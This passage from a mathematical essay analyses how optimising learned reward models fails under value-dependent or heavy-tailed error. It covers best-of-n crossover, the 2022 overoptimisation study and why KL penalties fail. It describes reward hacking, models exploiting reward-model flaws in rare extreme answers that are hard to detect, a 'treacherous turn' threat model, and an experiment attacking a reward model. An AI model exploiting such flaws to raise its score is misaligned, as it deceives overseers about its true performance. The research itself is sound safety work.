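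They also defended independence as a rough model. Some features of a plan raise its rating by making it better, such as a solution to a known safety problem, while others raise the rating without improving the plan, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone. A trick that makes the rater type a huge number need not affect the plan's quality. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the trick takes nothing away from the rest of the plan. But a document has limited room, and space used to persuade the reader can't be used to solve the problem, so the most persuasive plans could well be worse than average.

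Another commenter objected that the essay's practical advice was nearly empty. The advice was to have light-tailed errors, a reason why training differs from selection, or a reason why dependence works in the developers' favour. If independence is unrealistic, light-tailed errors alone offer no protection. Thomas replied that he expected similar theorems to hold under much weaker assumptions. He suggested it might be enough for the error to be light-tailed among the options at each level of true value, provided V was not too badly behaved.

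### An unbiased, light-tailed error that stops the gains

A counterexample in the same discussion, which Kwa and colleagues later printed in a footnote to their paper, shows that this suggestion needs a stronger condition than it first appears to need. In it, true value is standard normal. Options with true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others have no error. At every level of true value, the error is light-tailed and averages zero, so the score is unbiased.

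When error depends on value, an option with true value v passes the threshold t with probability F̄_v(t − v), where F̄_v is the tail function of the error among options with that true value. Better options still need less luck, but they may also have less luck available. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the chance of passing falls roughly like

exp(−(t − v)²/(2σ²))

The spread σ divides a term in t², where t is the threshold, while the advantage of an option with a higher true value v is only of order t·v. Differences in spread therefore matter more than differences in value when the threshold is high.

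In the counterexample, an option outside the noisy band passes only if its true value is at least t, and the probability of that falls like e^(−t²/2). The probability that an option inside the band passes falls more slowly, roughly like e^(−(t−1)²/8), so when t is large, nearly all the options that pass come from inside the band. Their true values can't exceed 1, so the average true value of the options that pass stays bounded.

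Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the correct limit is 1. Within the band, the error has the same normal distribution for every option, so selection tilts the distribution of true value by e^(r(t)·v) as before, with a hazard rate r(t) of about t/4. As t grows, the survivors crowd against the top edge of the band. Their average is 0.57 at t = 10, 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100. (The printed answer would be right for a power-law error inside the band, which in the limit would leave the distribution there unchanged, with an average of 0.)

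The corrected example still serves its purpose. If all options had the noisy error, the average would be 2.1 at t = 10 and 20 at t = 100, and would keep growing without limit. Removing the error from the best options limits what selection can achieve, even though it looks like an improvement. According to the original comment in the discussion, success with light-tailed error can be fragile. It depends on the evaluator being as likely to overrate excellent options as ordinary ones.

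### Moving the noisy band

The ceiling becomes a loss if the same error, with variance 4, affects only options with true value between −2 and −1, and all other options have exact scores. In the shop owner's pool, 86% of the sales figures would then be exact, and the unreliable ones would all belong to below-average applicants.

| Threshold | Fraction kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1.26 |
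| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.055% | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.011% | −1.26 |
| 10 | 1 in 900 million | −1.22 |

As t grows, the average tends to −1, the top edge of the new band. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 changes the owner's shortlist from excellent applicants to almost entirely bad ones. If the error were independent of the true value, the shortlist's average could never fall below the pool's average of 0.

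The usual checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. The score is unbiased at every level of skill, the error has no heavy tail, and the correlation between score and skill across the whole pool is 0.80. An owner who audited a random sample of figures would find most of them exact. To see the problem, the owner would have to notice that the errors all come from one group and know that this group will dominate the top of the ranking.

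### Harm without limit

In the last example, the damage stops at −1 because the noisy options are only moderately bad. If options can be arbitrarily bad and the worst ones have the largest errors, the damage may have no limit. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example of this in the solution to an exercise, with an evaluator who is as likely to overrate an option as to underrate it by the same amount.

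As a simple example, suppose an option's true value V is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size is exponentially distributed with rate 1. The score is exact when V is positive, but when V is negative it has an error of +V² or −V² with equal probability. An option worth −10 therefore scores either 90 or −110.

At a threshold of 2, the chooser keeps the top 10% of options, and their true values average 1.0. At a threshold of 6, the top 1.4% pass, and their average is −3.0. At a threshold of 90, about one option in 88,000 passes. Nearly all of those have a true value of −10 or less, and their average is −11. As the threshold t rises further, the average falls without limit, roughly like −√t.

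At any fixed true value, the error in this example takes at most two values, so it is bounded and therefore light-tailed. But over the whole pool, the chance that the error exceeds x is ¼·e^(−√x), which is heavy-tailed. Someone who measured the error separately at each true value would therefore miss the heavy tail that appears when the measurements are combined.

The errors of very bad options are enormous here, and a follow-up exercise asks for an example in which their variance stays bounded. Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang provides one. True value is never positive, and −V is exponential with rate 1. For every v, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its upper tail is a power law whose index depends on v:

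a(v) = 3 + 1/(1 − v)

The index is 4 for the best options, with v = 0, and falls towards 3 as v becomes more negative, so the error has a slightly heavier tail for worse options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the survivors' average true value falls without limit as the selection becomes stricter, and they call the optimisation "infinitely bad" for the goal.

The theorem doesn't give the speed, but a short calculation does. With t measured in units of the error's scale, an option with true value v passes with a probability of about t^(−a(v)). Multiplying by the density e^v, and leaving out factors that don't depend on v, gives a density among the survivors proportional to

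exp(v − log t/(1 − v))

The first term favours options near zero, which are more common, and the second favours worse options, whose errors have heavier tails. They balance at v = 1 − √(log t). To bring the typical survivor down to −9, t must be about 10⁴³, and fewer than one option in 10¹³⁰ would pass. The theorem shows that equal variances give no protection in principle. But with tails that differ this little, no real search would come near the disaster. The example with squared errors, by contrast, reaches −11 within a pool of a hundred thousand.

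### Two solvable cases of dependence

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to remove the assumption of independence and solve two cases exactly. In one of them, value and error are jointly normal with mean zero. Writing c for their covariance, they show that for large t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

The fraction is Cov(U, V)/Var(U), the slope of the straight line that Neyman pointed out. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than X, which keeps the slope positive because the covariance of X and V can't be negative enough to cancel Var(V). The average true value therefore grows without limit whatever that covariance is, and they conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both tails are light.

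The footnote example and its shifted version show that this conclusion is specific to jointly normal variables. When the variables are jointly normal, the error's average can shift with the true value V, but its spread stays the same. The harm in those examples came from differences in spread.

Even joint normality doesn't make optimisation safe if the error has the larger variance. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so each extra unit of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a unit. But this proxy's correlation with true value is already −0.35 in the unselected pool, and anyone who checked a modest sample would notice. The proxy never works well, so it is a poor model of a measure that fails because people optimise it.

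Majka and El-Mhamdi add that a negative covariance between the error and the true value raises the expected true value. This holds at a fixed threshold, but a negative covariance also reduces the spread of the scores, which makes that threshold harder to reach. The following table uses Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.25.

| Covariance | Slope at a fixed threshold | Average true value of the top 1 in 1,000 |
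|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 3.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 3.18 |

At equal optimisation pressure the ranking reverses, and the chooser does best when better options are also the overrated ones.

Their other case has heavy-tailed error. True value is exponential with rate 1, so the pool averages 1 and no option is worth less than 0. Given a true value v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

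exp(−v·((x/η)^a − 1)) for x above η

where η is the smallest possible error. The smaller v is, the more slowly this probability falls, so nearly worthless options have by far the largest errors. Averaged over the pool, the chance is (η/x)^a, a power law with index a. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the survivors' average true value approaches (η/t)^a. It therefore goes to zero, the worst possible value, which is a strong Goodhart effect by their definition.

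They point out that a larger a, and so a lighter tail, makes the average fall faster. With η = 1 and t = 10, the survivors average 0.01 when a is 2 and 0.001 when a is 3. Lighter error tails therefore appear more dangerous, the opposite of what was found for independent error.

Here too the comparison uses a fixed threshold. The fraction of options that pass is also about (η/t)^a, so in the limit the survivors' average true value equals the fraction kept, q, whatever the tail index a. Keeping the top 1% gives an average true value of about 0.01 with either tail. This happens because changing a stretches or compresses the errors without changing their order, and at high thresholds the ranking by score is almost the same as the ranking by error. In this example, selection fails because large errors are coupled with low true values, and the weight of the tail hardly matters.

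### Right answers against wrong ones

The dependence of error on true value is simple and measurable when choosing among answers to a mathematics problem. Each answer is either right or wrong, so true value takes only two levels, and the error depends on it whenever the reward model's scores are more spread out for one group than for the other. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies best-of-n in this setting. If a fraction p of a language model's answers are right, n draws contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

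Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. For large n, the top scores of the two groups are roughly μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) and μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n). The difference in means matters more when n is small, but the difference in standard deviations eventually outweighs it because it is multiplied by a term that grows with n. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for this case.

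Setting the two top scores equal gives the turning point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1, the turning point n* is e², or about 7, when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and e^12.5, or about 270,000, when they differ by 0.2. Someone drawing a few hundred answers would see serious harm in the first case and none in the second. Because the formula squares the ratio of the two differences and then exponentiates it, even a small mistake in estimating the difference between the standard deviations changes n* a lot.

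Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact optimum. For example, the formula leaves out p. The accuracies below, calculated by numerical integration, show how rough n* is when right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and p = ½.

| Answers drawn | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
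| Chance that the chosen answer is right | 50% | 60% | 65% | 63% | 56% | 45% | 21% |

The best n is 5, so the estimate of 7 is close, and stopping at n = 7 would lose almost nothing. By n = 100, choosing the top-scoring answer is worse than choosing one at random. If we write the score as U = V + X, where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is unbiased and its error is normal in both groups. It has the same defect as the shifted band, in a form that could easily arise in practice.

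If the two standard deviations were equal, the error would be independent of correctness, and accuracy would rise towards 100%. Accuracy would also approach 100% if right answers had the larger spread. This would hold even if they scored lower on average, though accuracy would then fall before it rose. The same reasoning applies to heavy-tailed scores, and Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving if the right answers have the heavier tail. With an imperfect reward model and normal scores, however, accuracy approaches 100% slowly. The chance of choosing a wrong answer falls only like a power of n, whereas the chance of drawing no right answer falls exponentially.

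To test this on real scores, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection with 10,000 answers per problem. It covers 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, from four sets of mathematics and programming problems. They scored every answer with six reward models and simulated best-of-n a thousand times for each n. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. As n grew, accuracy rose steadily in some settings but levelled off or declined in others, even though the sample became more likely to contain a right answer.

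They also tried to detect the danger without knowing which answers are right. Their method fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores drawn so far and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the right answers. If the curve with the lower mean is wider, the method stops drawing once it passes n*. With the reward model that was hacked most often, this improved accuracy and saved computation in the settings where best-of-n had declined. It did not improve accuracy where more draws would have kept helping.

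The method draws at least 32 answers before it can stop, because the approximation is unreliable for smaller samples. In the numerical example above, accuracy has already dropped from 65% to 56% by the 32nd answer. The method also fails if wrong answers score higher on average, since it then treats them as the right ones. The theory covers only problems with checkable answers, which leaves out most of what people ask language models to do.

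### The overoptimisation experiment of 2022

The best-known evidence that reward models fail under strong optimisation comes from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. They wanted to measure how far true value falls when a language model is optimised against a learned reward. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used this gold model to label about 100,000 comparisons between answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, while tracking the gold reward, so they could observe both V and U.

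The proxy score kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and declined. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting level, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- Best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons reached higher peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

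For best-of-n, the fitted curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Beyond these points both formulas fall below the starting level, which could not happen with independent error. But this drop is a property of the fitted formulas, and a good fit near the peak is weak evidence about what happens far beyond it.

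Independent heavy-tailed error would also produce the initial rise and later decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so that pattern alone doesn't show that error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. If error is light-tailed and independent of true value, their Theorem 4 implies that weakening the KL penalty should eventually raise true value without limit. Since Gao and colleagues saw a decline, at least one of these assumptions must fail, and Kwa and colleagues think it is independence. They suggest that a language model optimised for a high score may produce features that the proxy rewards and the true objective penalises.

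Gao and colleagues had proposed a similar mechanism. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length in general. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, past the point where extra length helps. The proxy's error is largest for these answers, so if they are also tedious to read, the largest errors occur on answers with low true value.

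Kwa and colleagues mention two other explanations. A more powerful search might find heavy-tailed rewards in the open models after all, or OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. Studying different models cannot rule out the second possibility. The comparison also rests on a theorem about a limit, while the experiment covers a finite range. A bounded gold reward could level off even if the error were independent of the true value, but it could not decline if the error were independent and had a log-concave density, as a normal error does.

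The scores collected by Yano and colleagues are more direct evidence, because we can use them to compare errors at known levels of true value. If error were independent of correctness, the scores of right and wrong answers to the same problem would be equally spread out, and often they aren't. This supports dependence as an explanation for reward models in general, though it can't show what happened in 2022 with other models and tasks. Kwa and colleagues hope that developers can build reward models whose errors are independent of human preferences, so that answers with large errors are at least no worse than the rest.

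## Does penalising distance from a trusted starting point make heavy-tailed error safe?

Engineers who train a language model on a learned reward usually maximise E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖Q), the trained model P's average score minus β for each nat of divergence from the base model Q. The reward model learned from answers similar to the base model's, so its errors should be small on such answers and may be large elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues say the penalty's main purpose is to limit the harm from these errors.

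In practice the penalty often helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary once the reward model had learned to score unfamiliar answers cautiously. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results than the penalty from steering training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model barely change its reward. These results concern today's reward models and don't show what the penalty does when errors are heavy-tailed.

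### A large gain for almost no divergence

KL divergence is an average over the new model's answers, so a change that affects very few of them adds little to it, even if it makes those answers trillions of times more likely. Kwa and colleagues use this to prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed score distribution Q with a finite mean, there is another distribution P whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from Q is as small as we like.

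To build P, we choose a gain c and a much higher level t. Under Q, a score exceeds t with probability F̄(t). P raises this probability to c/t and scales down the probability of all lower scores so that the total stays 1. Within each group, relative probabilities stay the same.

The gain is easy to bound. Shift the scores so that their mean under Q is zero. Scores above t then average more than t, and the others average at most zero. Since P moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from the lower group to the upper one, the mean rises by at least

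(c/t − F̄(t)) · t = c − t·F̄(t)

The last term vanishes as t grows because Q has a finite mean, so in the limit the gain is at least c.

The cost is also simple, because P(y)/Q(y) takes only two values:

KL(P‖Q) = (c/t)·log((c/t)/F̄(t)) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t)))

For large t the second term is negative, and the first is at most c·log(1/F̄(t))/t. If the tail were exponential with rate λ, log(1/F̄(t)) would be λt and this bound would stay at cλ. A heavy tail eventually lies above every exponential, so log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t and the bound goes to zero. (If the tail falls in irregular jumps, this may hold only for suitably chosen values of t, but those are enough.)

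The table shows the results for the tail x⁻³ and c = 10. With this tail, scores above t average 1.5t, so the gain is about 15 instead of the guaranteed 10. The last column shows the largest possible gain for a standard normal score at the same divergence.

| Level t | New chance of exceeding t | KL in nats | Gain in average score | Largest gain for a normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 14.8 | 1.45 |
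| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00029 | 15 | 0.024 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000038 | 15 | 0.0028 |

At t = 1,000,000, P raises a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Each affected answer contributes a log ratio of 30 nats, but only one answer in 100,000 is affected.

Increasing β doesn't solve the problem. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty in that row is only 0.29, against a gain of 15. The gain can also be made larger. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem by increasing the probability to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, which makes the gain grow without limit as t grows, while the divergence still vanishes. With the tail x⁻³ and t = 10¹², the gain is 377 and the divergence is about 0.000000015 nats. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any β.

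### Why a light tail prevents this

The opposite holds for light tails (Theorem 2). If the divergence is bounded, the mean is bounded too, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

A short proof compares P with a tilted distribution Q_λ, whose probabilities are proportional to Q(y)·e^(λU(y)). Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(P‖Q_λ) = KL(P‖Q) − λ·E_P[U] + log E_Q[e^(λU)]

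A KL divergence is never negative, so

E_P[U] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(λU)]) / λ

for every positive λ at which the average on the right is finite. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. A light-tailed score has at least one such λ, so a finite divergence can buy only a finite mean.

For the second half of the theorem, let U have mean zero under Q. As λ goes to zero, log E_Q[e^(λU)] shrinks faster than λ, so we can choose λ small enough to make that part of the bound negligible. With λ fixed, any sufficiently small divergence makes the other part negligible too.

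For a standard normal score, the log average is λ²/2, so the bound becomes KL/λ + λ/2. Its smallest value is √(2·KL), reached at λ = √(2·KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* derives this bound for every score with tails no heavier than a normal's, and adds a term proportional to KL for tails closer to exponential. For an exponential score with rate 1, the largest possible gain g satisfies g − log(1 + g) = KL. A KL of 10 nats then allows a gain of up to 12.6, compared with 4.5 for a normal score, but a tiny divergence still allows only a tiny gain.

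The identity also proves that exponential tilting is the best response to a KL penalty. With λ = 1/β, the penalised objective equals a constant minus β·KL(P‖Q_λ), so it is largest when P is the tilted distribution Q_λ. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity.

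At this optimum, log(P(y)/Q(y)) is U(y)/β minus a constant. If we average this under P and subtract its average under Q, we find that the gain in average score is exactly β·(KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)). The sum of the two KL terms is the Jeffreys divergence, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses to calculate the achievable gain in reward instead of only bounding it.

### From scores to language models

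Theorem 1 assumes that scores can be reweighted directly, but a language model can only choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 shows that the result still holds, because adding a particular token to a particular text always produces the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished answer.

The construction multiplies the probability of every complete answer that scores above t by one factor, and the probability of every other answer by a second factor. Since answers within each group keep their relative probabilities, the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of answers equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores.

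The last step is to turn the new distribution of answers into next-token probabilities. After any opening text, the probability of each possible next token is the share of the reweighted answers with that opening that continue with that token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives exactly its new probability. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the average per token is no larger than the divergence for the whole answer.

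Corollary 1 assumes that true value V is light-tailed and that the error makes the score U heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, a language model can then have an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the base model. Theorem 2, applied to V, implies that as this divergence goes to zero, the model's average true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. Unlike the earlier theorems on threshold selection, this argument doesn't assume that error and value are independent.

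The corollary doesn't guarantee that true value stays at the base model's level. Ruling out a fall requires applying Theorem 2 to −V, so the lower tail of V must be light as well. If instead an answer scoring s does harm of s², then under the tail x⁻³ the harm follows a power law with index 1.5. As t grows in the construction, the average true value falls without limit even though the divergence vanishes. If true value is heavy-tailed in both directions, a vanishing divergence is compatible with any average true value.

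*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online essay presenting the same theorems, points out that such a model would be hard to recognise from its behaviour. In the example with t = 1,000,000, someone reading a thousand of its answers would have a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one. The essay distinguishes this from a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing power. The rare failures here don't require the model to be aware of its situation or to have a hidden goal.

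### Light-tailed error under a penalty

In the favourable case, where V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true value at the penalised optimum grows without bound as β goes to zero (Theorem 4).

The tilted distribution gives a short proof. Since U = V + X, the weight on each option factorises:

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

Under independence, the joint density of V and X in the base model is f_V(v)·f_X(x). At the optimum it is therefore proportional to

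[f_V(v)·e^(v/β)] · [f_X(x)·e^(x/β)]

V and X are still independent, and V has the same distribution as it would if the reward contained no error. As β falls, this distribution moves towards the highest available values of V.

The error still makes optimisation less efficient, because raising X along with V adds divergence without adding true value. If V and X are standard normal and β = ½, the average true value is 2 with or without the error, but reaching it takes 4 nats of divergence with the error and 2 without. At 4 nats, optimising a reward without error would have raised the average true value to 2.8.

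The proof works only if E[e^(X/β)] is finite for every β, which light tails don't guarantee. Exponential error is light-tailed, so the theorem stated by Kwa and colleagues covers it, but the conclusion fails. If the error has rate 1, an optimum exists only when β is above 1. As β falls towards 1, the weight on true value V approaches e^V, so a standard normal V averages at most 1. Threshold selection reaches the same plateau with exponential error. When β is 1 or below, there is no optimum, because the error alone can raise the objective without limit, whatever happens to true value.

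### When the score has an upper bound

A real reward model's scores are bounded, so the penalised optimum always exists. In practice, safety depends on whether that optimum consists mostly of good answers or mostly of answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

Suppose the base model triggers a flaw with probability p, and the flawed answers all score B, measured from the average ordinary answer. Tilting multiplies the probability of a flawed answer by e^(B/β), up to a constant that applies to every answer. At the optimum, the odds of a flawed answer against an ordinary one are therefore

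p·e^(B/β) / ((1 − p)·E[e^(U/β)])

where the average in the denominator covers ordinary answers only. For small p, flawed answers are in the majority when

B > β·log(1/p) + β·log E[e^(U/β)]

The first term is the penalty for making a rare answer common. The second corrects for what the optimiser could gain from ordinary answers instead.

If p = 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1 and all ordinary answers score 0, the correction is zero, and flawed answers become the majority when B exceeds 0.1 × 13.8, or about 1.4. Their share of the output rises abruptly, from 2% at B = 1 to 55% at B = 1.4 and 98% at B = 1.8. If ordinary scores are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3, optimisation raises their average to 0.9. The correction is then 0.3²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.45, and B must exceed about 1.8 before flawed answers become the majority.

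*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) finds the same relation while studying why language models trained with reinforcement learning collapse onto a single strategy. At the penalised optimum, the best-rewarded strategy takes nearly all the probability once its lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds a threshold set by the log-odds against it in the base model. This holds whether the lead reflects real quality or a flaw, because the optimiser uses only the score.

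Without the correction, the criterion is roughly p > e^(−B/β), which compares the flaw's probability with an exponential tail. Heavy tails are therefore dangerous at every β, because they eventually lie above any exponential. Capping the score helps only if the cap is below the point where the heavy tail rises above that exponential. Suppose scores follow the power law with index 3, β is 10, and engineers reduce every score above the cap to the cap. About 2% of the optimised model's answers have the maximum score if the cap is 100, and about 83% do if it is 200.

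Some engineers bound the reward much more tightly. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, which rewards an answer with the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference answer, so no reward can exceed 1. At β = 0.1, a flaw can't dominate the trained model's answers unless the base model triggers it at least once in about 22,000 answers.

Bounding rewards has its own drawback when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. Much of its profit or loss may come from a few extreme days, and if engineers clip its rewards, it has no incentive to account for them. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping can be harmless in other cases, such as Atari games, where researchers training programs routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

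### How rare are bad answers in the base model?

The criterion offers little protection if the base model gives bad behaviour a fairly high probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can happen even when the model learned only from people who would never behave that way.

A penalty for distance from a model that imitates a trusted person doesn't limit distance from the person, because the model has to give some probability even to actions the person would never take. Suppose the person never takes a particular action, and the model predicts it with probability 0.001. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation. A second system that behaves exactly like the model takes the action one time in a thousand. Its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the person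 is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor. The predictor assigns a weight to every computer program that could be generating a person's actions, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues near-maximal reward. The two make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change their relative weight. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one.

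Twenty extra bits would thus give a probability of about one in a million, as in the example above. The extra code is short if the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it adds to the divergence only once over the system's whole lifetime. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extraordinarily slowly. Their result doesn't require a heavy tail, because their reward lies between 0 and 1.

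The proof concerns an ideal that no real model matches, and it assumes that near-maximal reward is a sign of danger. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They found that Mixtral, a large language model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours. A model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for distance from Mixtral exploited this tendency. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

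### Would training find these policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that language models with a high score, low divergence and no gain in true value exist, but not that training produces one. When the objective has no maximum, there are many ways to keep increasing it, and Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that score and divergence both grow without limit. True value could then grow too.

Kwa and colleagues consider failure more likely when engineers hold the divergence at a set level, as Ziegler and colleagues did in an early paper on RLHF by adjusting β during training to keep it near a target. By Theorem 2, a light-tailed true value can then rise only by a limited amount, while the error can raise the score without limit. They describe a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits a flaw, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits are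 extreme enough, they argue, the system can most easily raise its score further by giving up quality.

Suppose quality is standard normal, error follows the power law with index 3, and the limit is 10 nats. If the system uses all 10 nats to produce errors above a million, about a quarter of its answers can have them. Using one of those nats to improve quality instead would raise the average true value by at most 1.4 and lower the average score by about 37,000 points, so the system would devote almost none of them to quality. Unlike the models in Corollary 1, it would exploit the flaw so often that anyone reading its answers would notice.

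Their other example is a saturating reward, where the objective is a bounded function of the average score minus the KL penalty. Once the average score is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the system gains more by reducing the divergence towards zero. With heavy-tailed error it can do this while keeping its high average score, and true value falls back to the base model's level. This argument holds only if engineers apply the bounded function to the average over all answers. If they apply it to each answer separately, as PAR does, an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 answers can add at most 0.00001 to the average, and the incentive disappears.

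Another reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning works by raising the probability of answers the model has produced during training. In the first table's third row, the base model exceeds a score of a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so a billion samples would almost certainly contain no such answer. The best of them would typically score about 1,100. Training could move beyond that score only if making that answer more likely also made higher-scoring answers more likely.

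A related objection, from a commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, is that a model can learn such behaviour only if some of the extreme answers occur during training, and scores large enough to change the model should be easy to spot as outliers. The commenter allowed one exception, a model that works out its reward function and first produces the extreme answers after training. The author accepted the criticism and replaced "impossible" with "difficult" in the passage on detecting these models, but remained concerned about future training methods that optimise better in situations new to the model, or that hide the relevant rewards from people.

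Real networks also can't represent every set of next-token probabilities that Theorem 3 allows. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the effect of this limit when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β shrinks, the ideal optimum approaches the base model with its invalid answers removed, which keeps the full variety of valid ones. If the network can't represent that distribution, a small β favours any model with a higher share of valid answers, however little variety it has. The paper predicts that training will then collapse onto a few answers. Training can therefore produce a worse model than the theoretical optimum, even when the reward is bounded and correct.

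In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, with a KL penalty at β = 1. They used a stronger reward model only to judge the results. Because the small model's scores looked light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign.

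With these heavier tails, the training score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With the original scores, the two did not diverge so clearly. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power gave a similar pattern.

This shows that a KL penalty can fail in practice under a heavy-tailed reward, but the decline came as the divergence grew, whereas in Corollary 1 the divergence vanishes. Raising scores to a power also weakens the penalty relative to the reward, since a score of 2 becomes 256 at the eighth power while the penalty per nat stays the same. Some of the collapse may come from this stronger optimisation rather than from the shape of the tail.

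Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few extreme scores dominated the updates to the model, but the training algorithm, GRPO, complicates this explanation. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. In its usual form, it normalises each answer's score by subtracting the group average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no normalised score can exceed 2.7, however large the original score. But one enormous score also makes the other seven normalised scores nearly equal, so the model learns almost nothing from the differences in quality among those answers.

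In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from a weakness in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack a reward model by sending it raw token numbers without the prompt, which allowed meaningless sequences to score highly. Despite the KL penalty, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So training can find such flaws, although this set-up made them much easier to find than they are in ordinary RLHF. In both experiments, penalties based on Rényi divergence gave steadier results.

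## Which other limits on optimisation hold up under heavy-tailed error?

A KL limit fails against heavy-tailed error because its penalty for making a very rare option common is too small. Other limits impose a larger penalty. The heavier the error's tail, the more steeply the penalty must rise with the ratio L = P(y)/Q(y), the factor by which optimisation multiplies an option's probability.

In the earlier example with the tail x⁻³, the optimiser moved a probability of m = 1/100,000 onto options that score above a million. This made each of them L = 10¹³ times as likely, but the KL divergence was only about m·log L, or 0.0003 nats. If the divergence were m·L instead, it would be 100 million.

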